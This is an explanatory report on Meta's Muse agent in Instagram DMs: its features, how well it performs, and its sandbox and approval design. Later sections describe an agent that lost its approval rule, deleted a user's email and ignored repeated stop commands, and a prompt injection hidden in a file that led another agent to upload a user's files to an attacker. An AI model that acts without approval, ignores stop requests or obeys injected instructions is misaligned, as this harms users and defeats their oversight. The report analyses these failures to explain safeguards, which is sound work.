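# Meta's Muse AI agent in Instagram direct messages

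## What Meta added to Instagram in November 2026

Muse is Meta's personal AI agent, which answers questions and carries out tasks for its user. Meta, which owns Instagram, launched Muse as a separate app in the United States on 8 September 2026. On 24 November, it began adding Muse to Instagram's direct messages (DMs). Users can ask Muse about a post there or have it turn their saved posts into things such as a travel itinerary or a shopping list. The first countries to get it are the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan and Singapore.

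Meta announced the integration on its own social networks. The Spanish news agency Europa Press, in *Meta comienza a integrar su agente de IA Muse* (2026), cited a post on Threads, Meta's text-based network, inviting people to message Muse and make real plans out of their saved content. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, also posted about it. The Brazilian newspaper Estadão, in *Meta leva IA Muse ao Instagram para automatizar tarefas*, quoted Mosseri describing a more modest use, messaging Muse for more context on a post, place or product the user is looking at.

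Users in the five countries got Muse at different times. Faisal (2026), in *Meta Brings Muse Into Instagram DMs*, reported that Meta was releasing the feature gradually on iPhones and Android phones, so some people would wait a few days before it appeared in their inbox. TechRadar's headline, *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs* (2026), also refers only to "some" users.

*Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* (Bell, 2026) reported that Instagram will also suggest using the agent to sort through saved content. According to Faisal, when someone in the US or Canada saves a post, Instagram shows a prompt asking whether they want Muse to organise it. Muse can then file saved posts and reels (Instagram's short videos) into Collections, which are named folders of saved posts. The prompt probably has a large effect on how many people use the agent, because it reaches users who would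 never have thought of opening a chat with Muse, at a moment when they are already saving a post.

Reports differ on how much of this is available outside the US and Canada. Faisal, who writes for the small technology site Paktechstan, says only the prompt is limited to those two countries. Estadão says two functions are limited to them: sorting saved posts into Collections, and turning posts into shopping lists, itineraries or outfit ideas. If so, a user in Tokyo could ask Muse about a dish in a reel but could not have it write the shopping list. But Estadão also lists trip planning among the things Muse does in DMs generally, which is hard to reconcile with itineraries being unavailable in three of the five countries. Europa Press mentions no such split in its account of the Threads post, and describes making plans from saved content as the main reason to message Muse. The narrower limit,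 on the prompt alone, therefore looks more likely. This rests on second-hand reports, though, and users in Mexico, Japan or Singapore may get fewer features than the headlines suggest.

### Starting a conversation

According to Faisal, Meta requires people to link their Instagram account to a Muse account before they can use any of this, so anyone without a Muse account must sign up for one. People in all five countries can therefore get a Muse account, although Meta opened the agent only to Americans in September.

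After linking the accounts, the user opens a chat with Muse in the Instagram inbox, where it looks like any other thread. They can type a question or forward a post to it. The conversation also appears in the Muse app as what Meta calls a side chat. Europa Press, citing the technology site TechCrunch, adds that the user can continue it in either app. For example, someone could send Muse a reel about Lisbon on Instagram and continue planning a trip there that evening in the Muse app.

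That continuity is convenient, but it means that a user's Instagram conversations with Muse also appear outside Instagram, in the app where the user may have given the agent access to email or a calendar.

People probably can't call Muse into a chat with friends, at least for now. Faisal describes Muse as having its own ordinary thread, and Estadão describes users sharing posts with the bot and talking to it there. Neither mentions bringing it into another conversation. However, Europa Press lists recapping conversations among the things Muse can do, which could mean that it reads and summarizes the user's chats with other people. The phrase could also be a loose description of a more limited feature, since Faisal writes of asking Muse to catch the user up on what they have missed, and TechRadar of catching up on memes. If Muse does summarize group chats, it must have access to messages from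 friends who never linked an account, even if it never posts in the group.

A week before the Muse announcement, Meta presented Direct, a messaging app separate from Instagram for one-to-one and group chats (*Introducing Direct*, 2026). Faisal and Estadão both place the Muse thread in Instagram and do not mention Direct, so it is unclear whether the thread appears in both apps.

### Agents, models and the several things named Muse

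A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues. When a user gives it a question, the likely continuation is an answer, which the model produces a word or part of a word at a time. Many current models also take in images. A chatbot is a language model that replies to a user's messages but takes no other action.

To make an agent, engineers give the model tools, which are other programs it can use, such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. The model writes an instruction for a tool, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. The model then picks the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the agent needs something from the user. If a user wants a restaurant table on Friday, a chatbot can suggest restaurants, while an agent can open a restaurant's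 website, fill in the booking form and try 8:30 if it finds that 8:00 is full.

By this standard, a fair amount of what Muse does inside Instagram is close to chatbot work. A chatbot that could take in the recipe video could also write the grocery list, since the list is just text. Sorting saved posts into Collections goes beyond chatbot work because it changes the user's account. Any task that leads to a booking or purchase also goes beyond it.

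Meta has used the name Muse for several products, and the agent was not the first. Muse Spark, a family of language models, came earlier and was first used to power Meta AI. iPhone in Canada's *Meta Launches Muse Spark AI* (April 2026) describes it as the first model Meta released after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the company's leadership spent billions hiring AI talent from competitors.

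Meta AI is the company's older chatbot, which people could use in Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Facebook before the Muse agent existed. In April, the Muse Spark model was running the Meta AI app and website, and Meta planned to bring it to the other places where the chatbot was available in the following weeks. iPhone in Canada reported that the model could plan a trip using several subagents at the same time, with one drafting the itinerary while others compared destinations and looked for activities. Meta's users therefore already had AI travel planning when Muse arrived in their DMs.

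Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) presents a July upgrade to the model, designed for agentic tasks, with large gains in using tools and operating a computer. The cycle described above depends on those skills. Two months later, Meta launched an agent built on Muse Spark, so the chatbot and the agent use the same family of models. They differ mostly in what Meta has built around the model: the tools, the memory of what a user has told it, and a computer on which the agent can keep working.

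Muse Image, from the same week in July, is a separate tool that generates pictures. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) announced its release in Meta AI and its use in creative features on Instagram and WhatsApp. An Instagram user could therefore have used something named Muse for months without using the agent.

Meta's newest models are Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), published on 12 October, calls them the company's most capable models to date and recommends them for personal and professional agentic work. Five weeks earlier, Meta had described Muse Spark as its most capable model. When the agent reached Instagram, Faisal, writing the day after the announcement, still named Muse Spark as the model behind it.

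From here on, "Muse" without a further word means the agent.

### The September launch, and what has changed since

Meta had long been working towards Muse. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) notes that Zuckerberg had promoted it in a 6,500-word manifesto as a key next step, and that it runs on the latest generation of models developed under Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Talking to the agent works like texting, and users can name it, give it an avatar and adjust how it communicates.

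The larger difference from a chatbot is that Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, according to Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*. It returns to the user when something changes or when it needs approval. It can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate on the user's behalf. Meta's examples include getting a better price for a car, lowering a bill and adjusting a training plan as the user's circumstances change. Muse can pay through Link, a checkout service from the payments company Stripe, which issues a single-use card number so that the shop never gets the real one. Muse does all this on a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud, which Meta calls a Secure VM, and a second program, the Sentinel, controls what goes out to the internet.

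At launch, people in the US could reach Muse through its own app on iPhones and Android phones, on the web, or in WhatsApp. Meta said Muse would come to its AI glasses soon. Meta says Muse is free for most of what people need, and those who want to do more can subscribe. The announcement did not include subscription prices or a minimum age.

Meta designed Muse to work with Instagram from the beginning. In one of Meta's September examples, Muse turned a recipe reel that a person had saved on Instagram into a grocery list, then suggested a menu for a dinner party and recalled which guests had dietary restrictions. Social Media Today reported at the time that Meta would connect the agent to users' Facebook and Instagram profiles to give it more context. The November change is therefore smaller than it first appears. It let Instagram users ask Muse to turn saved posts into lists without leaving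 the app and, in the US and Canada, added a prompt that offers to organise the posts they save.

The change is still substantial for Meta's reach. With a separate app, Meta has to persuade people to download it and remember to use it. A thread in the Instagram inbox appears among conversations they already open, and they find the recipes and hotels in the feed of the same app. Faisal makes a similar point about putting the agent where discovery already happens.

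Meta has expanded Muse in other ways since September. According to Faisal, it reached Singapore in October and the United Kingdom in the same week as the Instagram launch, and UK regulators promptly raised privacy concerns. In early November, Meta began adding speech and expressive avatars to the Muse app (*Give Your Muse a Voice*, 2026). On 3 December, Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026) announced a physical device for talking to the agent, on sale through Muse and in Meta Lab stores.

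Muse therefore works in some countries where people could not message it on Instagram at launch, including the UK. Faisal found no announcement of Instagram support for the UK, India or the rest of Europe. Estadão expected the functions available only in the US and Canada to reach other markets soon, but gave no date.

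## How Muse turns saved posts into plans, and how well

Most of the tasks Meta advertises for Muse on Instagram follow the same steps. Muse takes in one or more posts, pulls out facts such as a café's name or a list of ingredients, looks up whatever the posts leave out, and writes a message or a list. Sorting saved posts is different because it changes the user's account. The tasks also differ in how much Muse has to look up and how much a mistake could harm the user.

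Facts can be hard to extract from a post because creators present them in different ways. The creator of a recipe reel may list the ingredients in the caption, show them as text on the screen, read them aloud, or only show them going into a pan. A program that reads only captions would do well on some reels and get almost nothing from others. Neither Meta's launch announcement nor Faisal's account of the Instagram feature explains which of these formats Muse can use.

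### The advertised tasks

TechRadar's headline mentions catching up on memes, which presumably means that the user forwards a meme or asks about one. A meme usually depends on something outside the picture, such as a film scene or last night's football match, so Muse has to recognise the reference, or search the web if the reference is newer than the model's training data. It then writes a short explanation, and a mistake there does the user little harm.

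Catching up seems to cover conversations as well. *Muse su Instagram, l'assistente AI di Meta arriva nei DM*, a Punto Informatico report that links to Instagram's own post about the feature, lists catching up on conversations the user has missed in other DMs. TechRadar also mentions summaries of the user's latest conversations, and Europa Press mentions recaps, so it is fairly likely that Muse can read other threads in the inbox. If so, it has to identify from friends' messages what the group decided and which questions are waiting for the user. If one friend suggests dinner at 7:00 and the group later settles on 8:00, a summary that gives the earlier time is worse than no summary.

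Punto Informatico gives Meta's own travel example, in which the user shares a post about a café and asks Muse to add it to an itinerary for Mexico City. Muse has to identify the café from the caption, a location tag or a sign in the video, and pick the right branch if there are several. To add the stop at a sensible point, it also needs the existing itinerary, the café's opening hours and the distance from the other stops that day.

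Building a whole itinerary from saved reels is much more work. Estadão describes Muse finding attractions and places to stay near the location in a travel post, looking up flights and prices, and suggesting activities. Saved reels contain very little of this information. A creator's video of a waterfall doesn't include the user's travel dates or budget, so Muse must get those from the user or elsewhere. Two of the reels may show the same market under different names, and a restaurant in a reel from 2023 may have closed. Muse also has to put the stops in an order that keeps travel short and reaches each place while it is open. Six stops have 720 possible orders, and a well-written itinerary can still send someone to a museum on a day it is closed.

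Meal planning needs less searching and more arithmetic. Faisal and Punto Informatico describe turning a recipe video into a shopping list, and TechRadar also mentions preparing meals for the week. To make a list from one video, Muse only has to find the ingredients and write them down. Planning a week also requires it to choose among the saved recipes, assign them to days, adjust each one to the number of people eating, and add up shared ingredients.

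Comparing products depends mostly on current information. When a user forwards a post showing a product, Muse looks for prices and alternatives. Punto Informatico gives the example of searching for a Black Friday deal on a pair of shoes. Muse has to identify the exact model, since last year's version may look almost the same and cost half as much. Then it has to find shops that have the user's size in stock and compare the total cost, including shipping. A pair at $90 with $15 shipping costs more than one at $99 with free delivery. Muse gives the user the comparison and should ask for approval before it buys anything.

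Muse can also turn a user's saved fashion reels into outfit ideas, according to Punto Informatico. Unless the user has told Muse what is in their wardrobe, those ideas will mostly be clothes they would have to buy.

Instagram users have been able to sort saved posts by hand, one at a time, since April 2017, when the company introduced Collections. It had added the option to save posts four months earlier. MacRumors (2017) reported that 46 percent of users had saved at least one post in those four months, and that users alone could see what they had saved. According to Estadão, Muse groups saved posts by theme and interest when the user asks.

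To sort a user's saved posts, Muse has to decide what each post is about and which folders would be useful. It doesn't need to look anything up. These decisions are partly a matter of taste, since a reel about a noodle shop in Osaka could go under "Japan", "Restaurants" or "Recipes to try". Mistakes do little harm as long as the user can reverse them, and both Estadão and Punto Informatico report that users can ask Muse to undo an action. The sources differ on whether users outside the US and Canada can have their posts sorted. Punto Informatico's account matches Faisal's, while TechRadar's is closer to Estadão's.

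### What "based on your activity" means

TechRadar says in its headline that Muse's help "will all be based on your activity", and in its summary that meal plans, itineraries and outfits are "based on your algorithm". These phrases could refer to several sets of data. Which ones Muse uses matters to users because some contain things they chose to keep, and others contain things they may not remember looking at.

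In the simplest case, the user picks a post and sends it to Muse in the chat like any other message. There is little doubt about this use, since all the detailed reports describe it and Punto Informatico attributes the café example to Meta.

Saved posts are a larger store, which may go back years. Muse must have access to at least some of them to sort them into Collections. It is unclear from the reports whether Muse reads all of them as soon as a user links their accounts, or only when the user asks for something that needs them. The user's other DMs are a separate store, and the evidence that Muse can use them is the mention of missed conversations.

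Likes and viewing history are separate from saved posts. Someone might watch twenty reels about pregnancy and save none of them. A meal plan or itinerary made from saved posts would reveal nothing about that, but an agent that drew on viewing history could bring it up.

"Your algorithm" may be a loose reference to an Instagram feature with almost the same name. *Instagram Updates and News 2026* (Kata, 2026) describes Your Algorithm as a set of topic preferences, based on users' activity in the app, that they can select and adjust to control their recommendations. Instagram first tested it for Reels in October 2025, extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and later brought it to the main feed. Kata doesn't connect it with Muse. If Muse did use these topics, it would have a rough list of interests, such as hiking or Korean food, which would help with suggestions but wouldn't include the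 ingredients for a recipe.

Instagram's rules would probably allow a broad reading of "activity". Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, describes a 16 December 2025 revision that brought "AI at Meta" under the privacy policy. The revised policy lets Meta use information it collects across its products to personalise features in its AI, and for other purposes, including advertising. But the revision came nine months before Muse existed, and permission to use data is weak evidence that a particular feature uses it.

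Muse also has a memory, separate from anything Instagram records. Meta says Muse learns from conversations and can act on a detail the user mentioned only once, or make a suggestion without being asked. These details can come from anywhere the user talks to Muse. If someone tells Muse in September that their sister is vegetarian, it might use that when they ask for a dinner plan on Instagram in December.

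Meta described this memory when it launched Muse, before the Instagram feature existed. The Instagram thread very likely uses the same memory, because the conversation also appears in the Muse app and Punto Informatico reports that people using the feature can ask Muse to forget a piece of information. Memory can also make a plan worse if Muse treats a temporary request, such as "no dairy this week", as a lasting preference.

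The last source is other apps the user has connected, such as email or a calendar. Meta says people choose which apps Muse connects to and how much access it gets. A calendar could supply the dates for a trip, and an email could contain the hotel booking. Meta's announcement describes these connections for Muse in general. It is reasonable to infer that a request typed in Instagram can also use a connected inbox, since the agent and account are the same.

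There is good evidence that Muse uses posts the user sends and posts the user has saved. It probably also uses messages in other DMs when the user asks for a summary, and it very probably uses memory. Its use of likes and viewing history is unconfirmed. TechRadar's wording suggests it, but every task TechRadar lists would work without them.

### An illustration: five recipe reels and four people to feed

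In this hypothetical example, a user has saved five recipe reels and asks Muse to plan five dinners for four people and make one combined shopping list.

Muse first has to find how many people each recipe serves. It then multiplies every quantity by four and divides by that number.

| Saved reel | Serves, as posted | Multiply by | Main ingredients for four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickpea curry | 2 | 2 | 2 onions, 2 tins of chickpeas, 400 ml of coconut milk |
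| Chicken traybake | 4 | 1 | 2 onions, 8 chicken thighs, 800 g of potatoes |
| Tomato pasta | 1 | 4 | 2 onions, 400 g of pasta, 600 g of tomatoes |
| Satay noodles | 2 | 2 | 250 g of noodles, 400 ml of coconut milk, peanut butter (amount missing) |
| Black bean tacos | 6 | 2/3 | 2 onions, 2 tins of black beans, 8 tortillas |

Next, Muse adds up the ingredients that appear in more than one recipe. Four of the dinners need two onions each, which makes eight. The curry and the noodles each need 400 ml of coconut milk, so the list should have 800 ml, or two ordinary tins. Everything else appears in only one recipe and goes onto the list unchanged.

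Suppose Muse skipped the scaling and added up the quantities as the creators gave them. The list would have six and a half onions and one tin of coconut milk. The number of onions would look about right, because the excess in the tacos recipe would partly offset the shortage in the curry and the pasta. Most people would notice that 100 g of pasta is too little for four, but they could easily miss the shortage of coconut milk until they started cooking the second dish that needs it.

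A wrong serving size is harder to spot. If the curry in the reel serves two but the creator never says so, Muse might assume it serves four, which is common for a dinner recipe. The list would then have only one tin of chickpeas for four people. Nothing on it would look odd, so the user could only catch the mistake by going back to the reel, which is the work they were hoping to avoid.

The missing amount of peanut butter hardly matters for shopping, since one jar will almost certainly be enough, but it matters when someone cooks the dish. Muse could ask the user for the amount, or estimate it from similar recipes and mark it as an estimate. A missing amount of chicken would be a bigger problem, because the user needs it to know how much to buy. In either case, the worst response would be to leave the ingredient off the list because the creator gave no amount.

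Units can also cause errors, particularly because Muse launched in both the United States and Japan. A US cup is about 237 ml and a Japanese cup is 200 ml. If Muse treats the cups in a Japanese recipe as US cups, every quantity given in cups will be nearly a fifth too large.

Suppose one of the four people is allergic to peanuts. Muse can take this into account only if it finds the allergy in the request, in its memory, or perhaps in a message or a connected app. In Meta's launch example, Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions before a dinner party, so Meta clearly intends this to work, but it can still fail. The user may never have mentioned the allergy, or may have mentioned it without making clear that this person would be at dinner. Muse may have the allergy in memory but not use it for this request. Or the creator may use a jar of "satay sauce" and never mention peanuts, so Muse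 has to infer that the sauce contains them.

Even when Muse catches the peanut allergy, it still has to update the shopping list. If it replaces the satay noodles with a dish that doesn't use coconut milk, it has to remove the peanut butter and noodles and reduce the coconut milk from two tins to one. If it changes the dinner plan but not the list, the user still buys peanut butter.

The chance of an error also grows with the length of the list. Say each of the five recipes has eight ingredients, so Muse must get forty quantities right. If it gets each one right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all forty are right is 0.98 to the fortieth power, or about 45%. At 99% per ingredient, it is about 67%. Real errors aren't independent, since a wrong serving size makes all eight quantities in a recipe wrong at once. But an agent that gets nearly every single fact right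 can still make a mistake in about half its lists.

Most of these mistakes would mean an extra trip to the shop for the user. The allergy mistake is far more serious, so it makes sense to state allergies in the request, even if Muse should already have them in memory, and to read the ingredients before cooking.

### How well Muse does these things

The most detailed evidence on Muse's quality comes from Meta employees and predates the Instagram feature. In September 2026, Reuters reviewed internal posts in which employees praised Muse's travel planning but reported repeated logouts, exposed iCloud photos, and monitoring tasks that stopped after about 15 minutes.

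The problem with monitoring matters because Meta promises that Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. An agent that stops after 15 minutes could still compare today's prices for a pair of shoes, which might take a few minutes, but it couldn't track the price for days to catch a drop over Black Friday weekend. A user who believes Muse is tracking the price would also be worse off than one who never asked, since they would have no reason to check it themselves.

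Repeated logouts would cause the most trouble when Muse needs the user's account on another website, such as a hotel booking site or a supermarket. Muse can write a grocery list without logging in, but it can't add the groceries to the user's online basket if the shop has logged it out. Sorting saved posts probably depends on the link between the Instagram and Muse accounts, so problems with other websites shouldn't affect it much.

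The iCloud photo failure is different because it involves private data that Muse doesn't need for any of the saved-post tasks. Someone who only wants shopping lists and itineraries has no reason to give Muse access to their photo library.

The praise for travel planning is the most encouraging finding for the Instagram feature, since itineraries are among its main advertised uses. It is unclear how much the praise covers, because people may be impressed by a well-organised list of good places and only discover a wrong opening time when they arrive.

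These posts are useful because employees wrote them for colleagues and not as advertising. They show that people who used Muse ran into these failures, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often Muse fails. Employees testing their own company's product are supposed to report faults, so their posts probably contain more failures than ordinary use would. Meta has also had time since September to fix the problems.

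TechRadar used Muse and reported finding it "an incredibly helpful assistant" when "in the right setting". That judgement is about Muse in general, and TechRadar doesn't give a success rate for shopping lists or itineraries. Faisal, Estadão and Punto Informatico describe what the Instagram feature is meant to do but don't report any trials of their own.

Neither these reports nor Meta's launch announcement includes measurements of the Instagram feature's performance. Scores from general tests of AI agents could only partly fill that gap. For example, a travel-planning test that gives an agent a written request with dates, a budget and preferences doesn't test whether the agent can work out what a saved video contains, which is central to this feature.

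A direct test would not be hard to design. Testers could collect a few hundred recipe reels, including some where the creator only speaks the quantities or leaves them out, and have people write the correct shopping list for each. They could then count how many ingredients Muse gets right and how many whole lists contain no mistakes. The two numbers could differ widely, as the arithmetic above suggests, and the second is closer to what a user cares about. Testers would need to count allergy mistakes separately, since an average would combine them with minor ones, such as a missing onion.

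For itineraries, testers could check whether each place exists, whether it is open at the planned time and whether the traveller can get there from the previous stop. They would also need to compare Muse with a person doing the same job by hand, and include the time spent checking Muse's work, because a user who has to rewatch all five reels to trust the shopping list saves very little time.

Until someone runs such a test, the best way to estimate Muse's reliability is to look at what each task involves. Muse is probably most reliable with a single post whose caption contains everything it needs, such as a recipe with full quantities. It is probably less reliable when it has to combine many videos, look up facts that change, or monitor something for days. Sorting saved posts falls in between. Muse will probably put some in the wrong folder, but the user can quickly spot and move them.

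## What Muse may do alone and what needs approval

How closely a person needs to supervise a task depends on what Muse changes in doing it. Muse can pay for things as well as plan them, so a wrong hotel booking can cost hundreds of dollars, whereas a wrong shopping list means an extra trip to the shop.

An answer changes only what the user believes, and a draft has no effect until the user acts on it. An action takes effect whether or not the user is looking. SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* gives the example of an agent that reads a colleague's email and sends the reply by itself.

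| Task | Level | What Muse changes | If Muse gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a post or comparing prices | Answer | Nothing | The user believes something false, or overpays |
| Writing an itinerary, meal plan or shopping list | Draft | Nothing, until the user follows it | A closed museum or a missing ingredient |
| Sorting saved posts into Collections | Action | Folders in the user's own account | The user moves the posts back |
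| Sending dinner invitations | Action | Friends receive messages | The user has to write to everyone again |
| Booking and paying for a hotel | Action | Money leaves the user's account | The user depends on the hotel for a refund |

These levels don't exactly match how much harm a mistake could do. Sorting posts is an action, but a misplaced reel harms nobody. Muse could put an allergic guest in hospital by including peanuts in a meal plan, even though the plan is only a draft. No approval step will catch that mistake, because Muse doesn't need permission to write a draft.

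According to Meta, Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Both involve someone outside the user's accounts and are hard to undo. Meta's launch announcement doesn't give a full list of sensitive actions, so it is unclear whether Muse needs approval to sort posts into Collections. It probably needs no separate approval once the user has accepted Instagram's offer to organise them, since the user can undo the result.

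### The machine Muse runs on

Meta published its most detailed account of the design on the day it launched Muse. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) assumes that any such agent will make mistakes and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the material it reads, and describes a system meant to limit the damage. Sheasha is a vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, so this is Meta's description of its own product. It predates the Instagram thread by eleven weeks, but the thread very likely uses the same system because it connects to the same Muse account.

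Meta gives each user a Secure VM, a virtual machine with its own storage and browser. A virtual machine is a computer simulated by software, so many can share one physical machine without reading each other's data. Muse works inside a closed-off part of the VM, which Sheasha calls a cell, along with the user's files and the tools Muse runs. The services that protect the user run outside the cell. Even if Muse gained full administrator rights inside the cell, it would have only an ordinary user's rights on the rest of the VM.

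Passwords and access keys stay outside the cell. *Meta just launched its most important product since WhatsApp and Instagram* (UncoverAlpha, 2026), an enthusiastic investor newsletter that summarises Sheasha's post, explains how Muse can still use them. When Muse reads the user's Gmail, the code in the cell holds only a placeholder, and a separate service replaces it with the real key as the request leaves the machine. Someone who tricked Muse into printing its keys would therefore get only the placeholder.

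Website logins work in a similar way, with a separate service entering the password into the form. Muse gets a structured description of the page instead of its underlying code, and it can't run its own programs there. The email connection filters out one-time passcodes and password-reset links, because anyone who controls an inbox can usually use them to take over the owner's other accounts.

These measures protect the credentials but do much less to stop Muse from using them badly. For example, an agent can send the wrong email from an account without ever learning its password.

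The Sentinel decides what Muse may do alone and what needs the user's approval. It runs outside the cell, and Muse can't override it. According to UncoverAlpha, the Sentinel checks where each outgoing request is going and what it contains, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) adds that the Sentinel first looks for an existing policy that permits the action and asks the user if it finds none.

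The Sentinel sends its question to the user without passing it through the model. If the model wrote the question, an error or manipulation could lead it to describe a $900 payment as a $90 one, and the user would approve the payment without knowing the real amount.

To keep the number of questions down, the system tracks which of Muse's processes have read personal data. The Sentinel can automatically allow a low-risk request from a process that has read none. Once a process has read personal data, such as the user's email, its requests go to the approval procedure.

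The design offers less protection when someone takes over the app that controls the agent. In September, Columbus (2026) reported in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that malware already on a person's Mac could steal the token the Muse app used to control the agent. Meta fixed the flaw within a day.

### What a user can allow in advance

Users give Muse read and write permissions separately. With read permission for email, Muse can find a hotel confirmation, but it needs write permission to reply to the hotel. Someone who only wants itineraries from saved reels could let Muse read their calendar without granting any write permissions, so it couldn't change anything by mistake.

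Axios reports that users can also limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. Either "Book this hotel, for up to $500, by Friday" or "book my travel" would let Muse book the hotel, but the second would still apply next month, when the user may have forgotten giving it.

Other companies offer similar choices. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an approval card that may let a user decline an action, allow it once, also allow future low-risk actions, or, for some personal accounts, always allow supported actions. Broader permissions reduce interruptions, but they also mean the user approves actions they haven't seen yet.

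Muse also keeps what Meta calls a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. The planned actions are the more useful part, because the user can still stop an email that Muse plans to send tomorrow. The record of past actions helps the user fix mistakes and work out which permission was too broad.

### One hotel booking, from the reel to the payment

Suppose a user has saved a reel of a small hotel in Lisbon, sends it to Muse in the Instagram thread, and asks for three nights in March for under $500. The hotel and prices are invented, but the steps follow the design Meta described in September.

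Muse identifies the hotel from the caption or the location tag. If the user has let it read their calendar, it looks for free days and picks 12 to 15 March.

It then looks up the rates in the browser on its virtual machine, which the user can watch. Loading each page sends a request to the internet, so the Sentinel checks it. If the process has read nothing personal, these requests can go through without interruption. It is unclear whether a saved reel counts as personal data. If it does, Muse might need permission even to look up the hotel.

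The hotel offers a non-refundable rate of $150 a night and a refundable rate of $175. Three nights cost $450 or $525, so Muse chooses the non-refundable rate to stay within the $500 limit. This is a reasonable reading of the request, but it is also the most important decision in the booking, and Muse makes it before asking for any approval.

To reserve the room, Muse enters the user's name, email address and dates. The Sentinel looks for a permission that covers sending these details to this site. If there is none, it asks the user. If the site requires a login, the credential service fills in the password.

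On a site that already has the user's card, the user gets an approval request with the exact details at every checkout, according to UncoverAlpha. On a new site, Muse can pay through Link, with a card number from Stripe that works only for that merchant, that amount and a limited time. Meta promises generally that Muse will check with the user before purchases, so the user should get a request in this case too. It is unclear whether that request would appear in the Instagram thread or only in the Muse app.

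If the user approves, Muse completes the payment and the booking goes into its record. If the user declines, no money moves.

The one-time card number protects against theft and overcharging. A thief who copied it from the hotel's files couldn't use it elsewhere, and the hotel couldn't charge $600 to it. But the payment would still go through if Muse had booked the wrong weekend, because the merchant and the amount would both be right. Link's purchase protections cover damaged or lost items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases, which seem more useful for goods than for a hotel room. Because the rate is non-refundable, the user could lose the full $450.

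### Does approval keep the user in control?

The case for trusting an agent with money and email depends heavily on the approval step. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Muse asks the user before every action that matters.
2. The user understands what each request would do.
3. The user reads each request before answering it.
4. Therefore nothing that matters happens unless the user has decided that it should.

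It also assumes that the agent waits for an answer and stops when the user tells it to. That assumption failed in February 2026 for Summer Yue, then director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose job was making AI systems do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent unrelated to Muse, on a Mac mini.

She explained what went wrong in her original posts on X, which the blogger Willison (2026) reproduced along with a description of her screenshot. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces earlier material with a shorter version because the model can only work with so much text at once. Her instruction was lost, and the agent started deleting. She sent three messages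 between 6:01 and 6:03 pm telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

Later accounts disagree about what Yue lost. Axios wrote that the agent deleted files from her Mac, while Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reported that it wiped her entire inbox. Yue's own posts are about email. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* also quoted a message in which she complained to the agent that it had been deleting her emails without approval. One command in her screenshot targeted mail from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. So the agent deleted email, though probably not all of it. It ran on the Mac, which may be why Axios wrote that it deleted files.

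Yue called it a rookie mistake, according to Tom's Hardware. Her approval rule existed only as a sentence in the conversation, so it disappeared when the conversation was shortened. Microsoft says a prompt can't guarantee what an agent will do, and argues for putting controls where the agent can't reach them. The Sentinel fits that description, since it would still check what Muse sent out even if Muse lost every instruction the user had given it.

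The Sentinel might not have saved Yue's inbox. If a user gives Muse write permission for email so that it can tidy up, that permission might also cover deleting messages, and the Sentinel could then allow any number of deletions. Meta's examples of sensitive actions are sending and buying. If Meta doesn't also count deleting as sensitive, the user would get no approval request, and the claim that Muse asks before every action that matters would be false.

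It can also be false in other ways. In the hotel example, the user is asked about paying $450 but not about choosing the non-refundable rate. An action can also be unsafe even when its destination is approved. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in which Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, followed instructions hidden in a file and uploaded a user's other files to an attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own servers, which were on the list of permitted addresses. Muse's Sentinel examines the content of requests as well as the address, which should help, but it still has to recognise when a particular upload is one it should stop.

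Whether users understand a request depends mostly on how it is worded. Almost any ordinary Instagram user can judge "Pay $450 to this hotel", but far fewer could judge a request to send certain data to an unfamiliar web address. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its own products. It had asked programmers to approve individual commands in Claude Code, its coding agent, because they could read them, but it used a sealed virtual machine with fixed limits for Cowork because it didn't think office workers should have to judge such commands. Meta has taken a similar approach with the Secure VM, and leaves users to decide on things like purchases, about which they have more information than the software does.

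A clear approval request can still rest on an earlier mistake. If Muse misread the calendar, "12 to 15 March, $450" accurately describes a booking the user doesn't want, and they will notice only if they remember their own plans. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta acknowledges errors in multi-step reasoning even in its newer Muse Wonder models, and recommends human confirmation before irreversible actions. That is sensible advice, but the confirmation comes at the end, when the earlier steps are hardest to see. A request that listed the dates, their source and the cancellation terms would give the user a much better chance of catching the mistake.

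The weakest premise is probably that people read what they approve. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. A high approval rate is expected when an agent behaves well, and it doesn't show how often users approved requests they should have refused. But Anthropic also reports that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, and that this problem appeared within weeks of launch. Most of these users were programmers, who had the expertise to spot a bad command.

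Meta executives told Axios that asking people to approve every small action can lead them to approve requests by reflex, which undermines safety. Muse therefore asks about more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk ones proceed if the user has already authorised them. There is some evidence that approval requests can be reduced. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it could work freely, requests fell by 84%.

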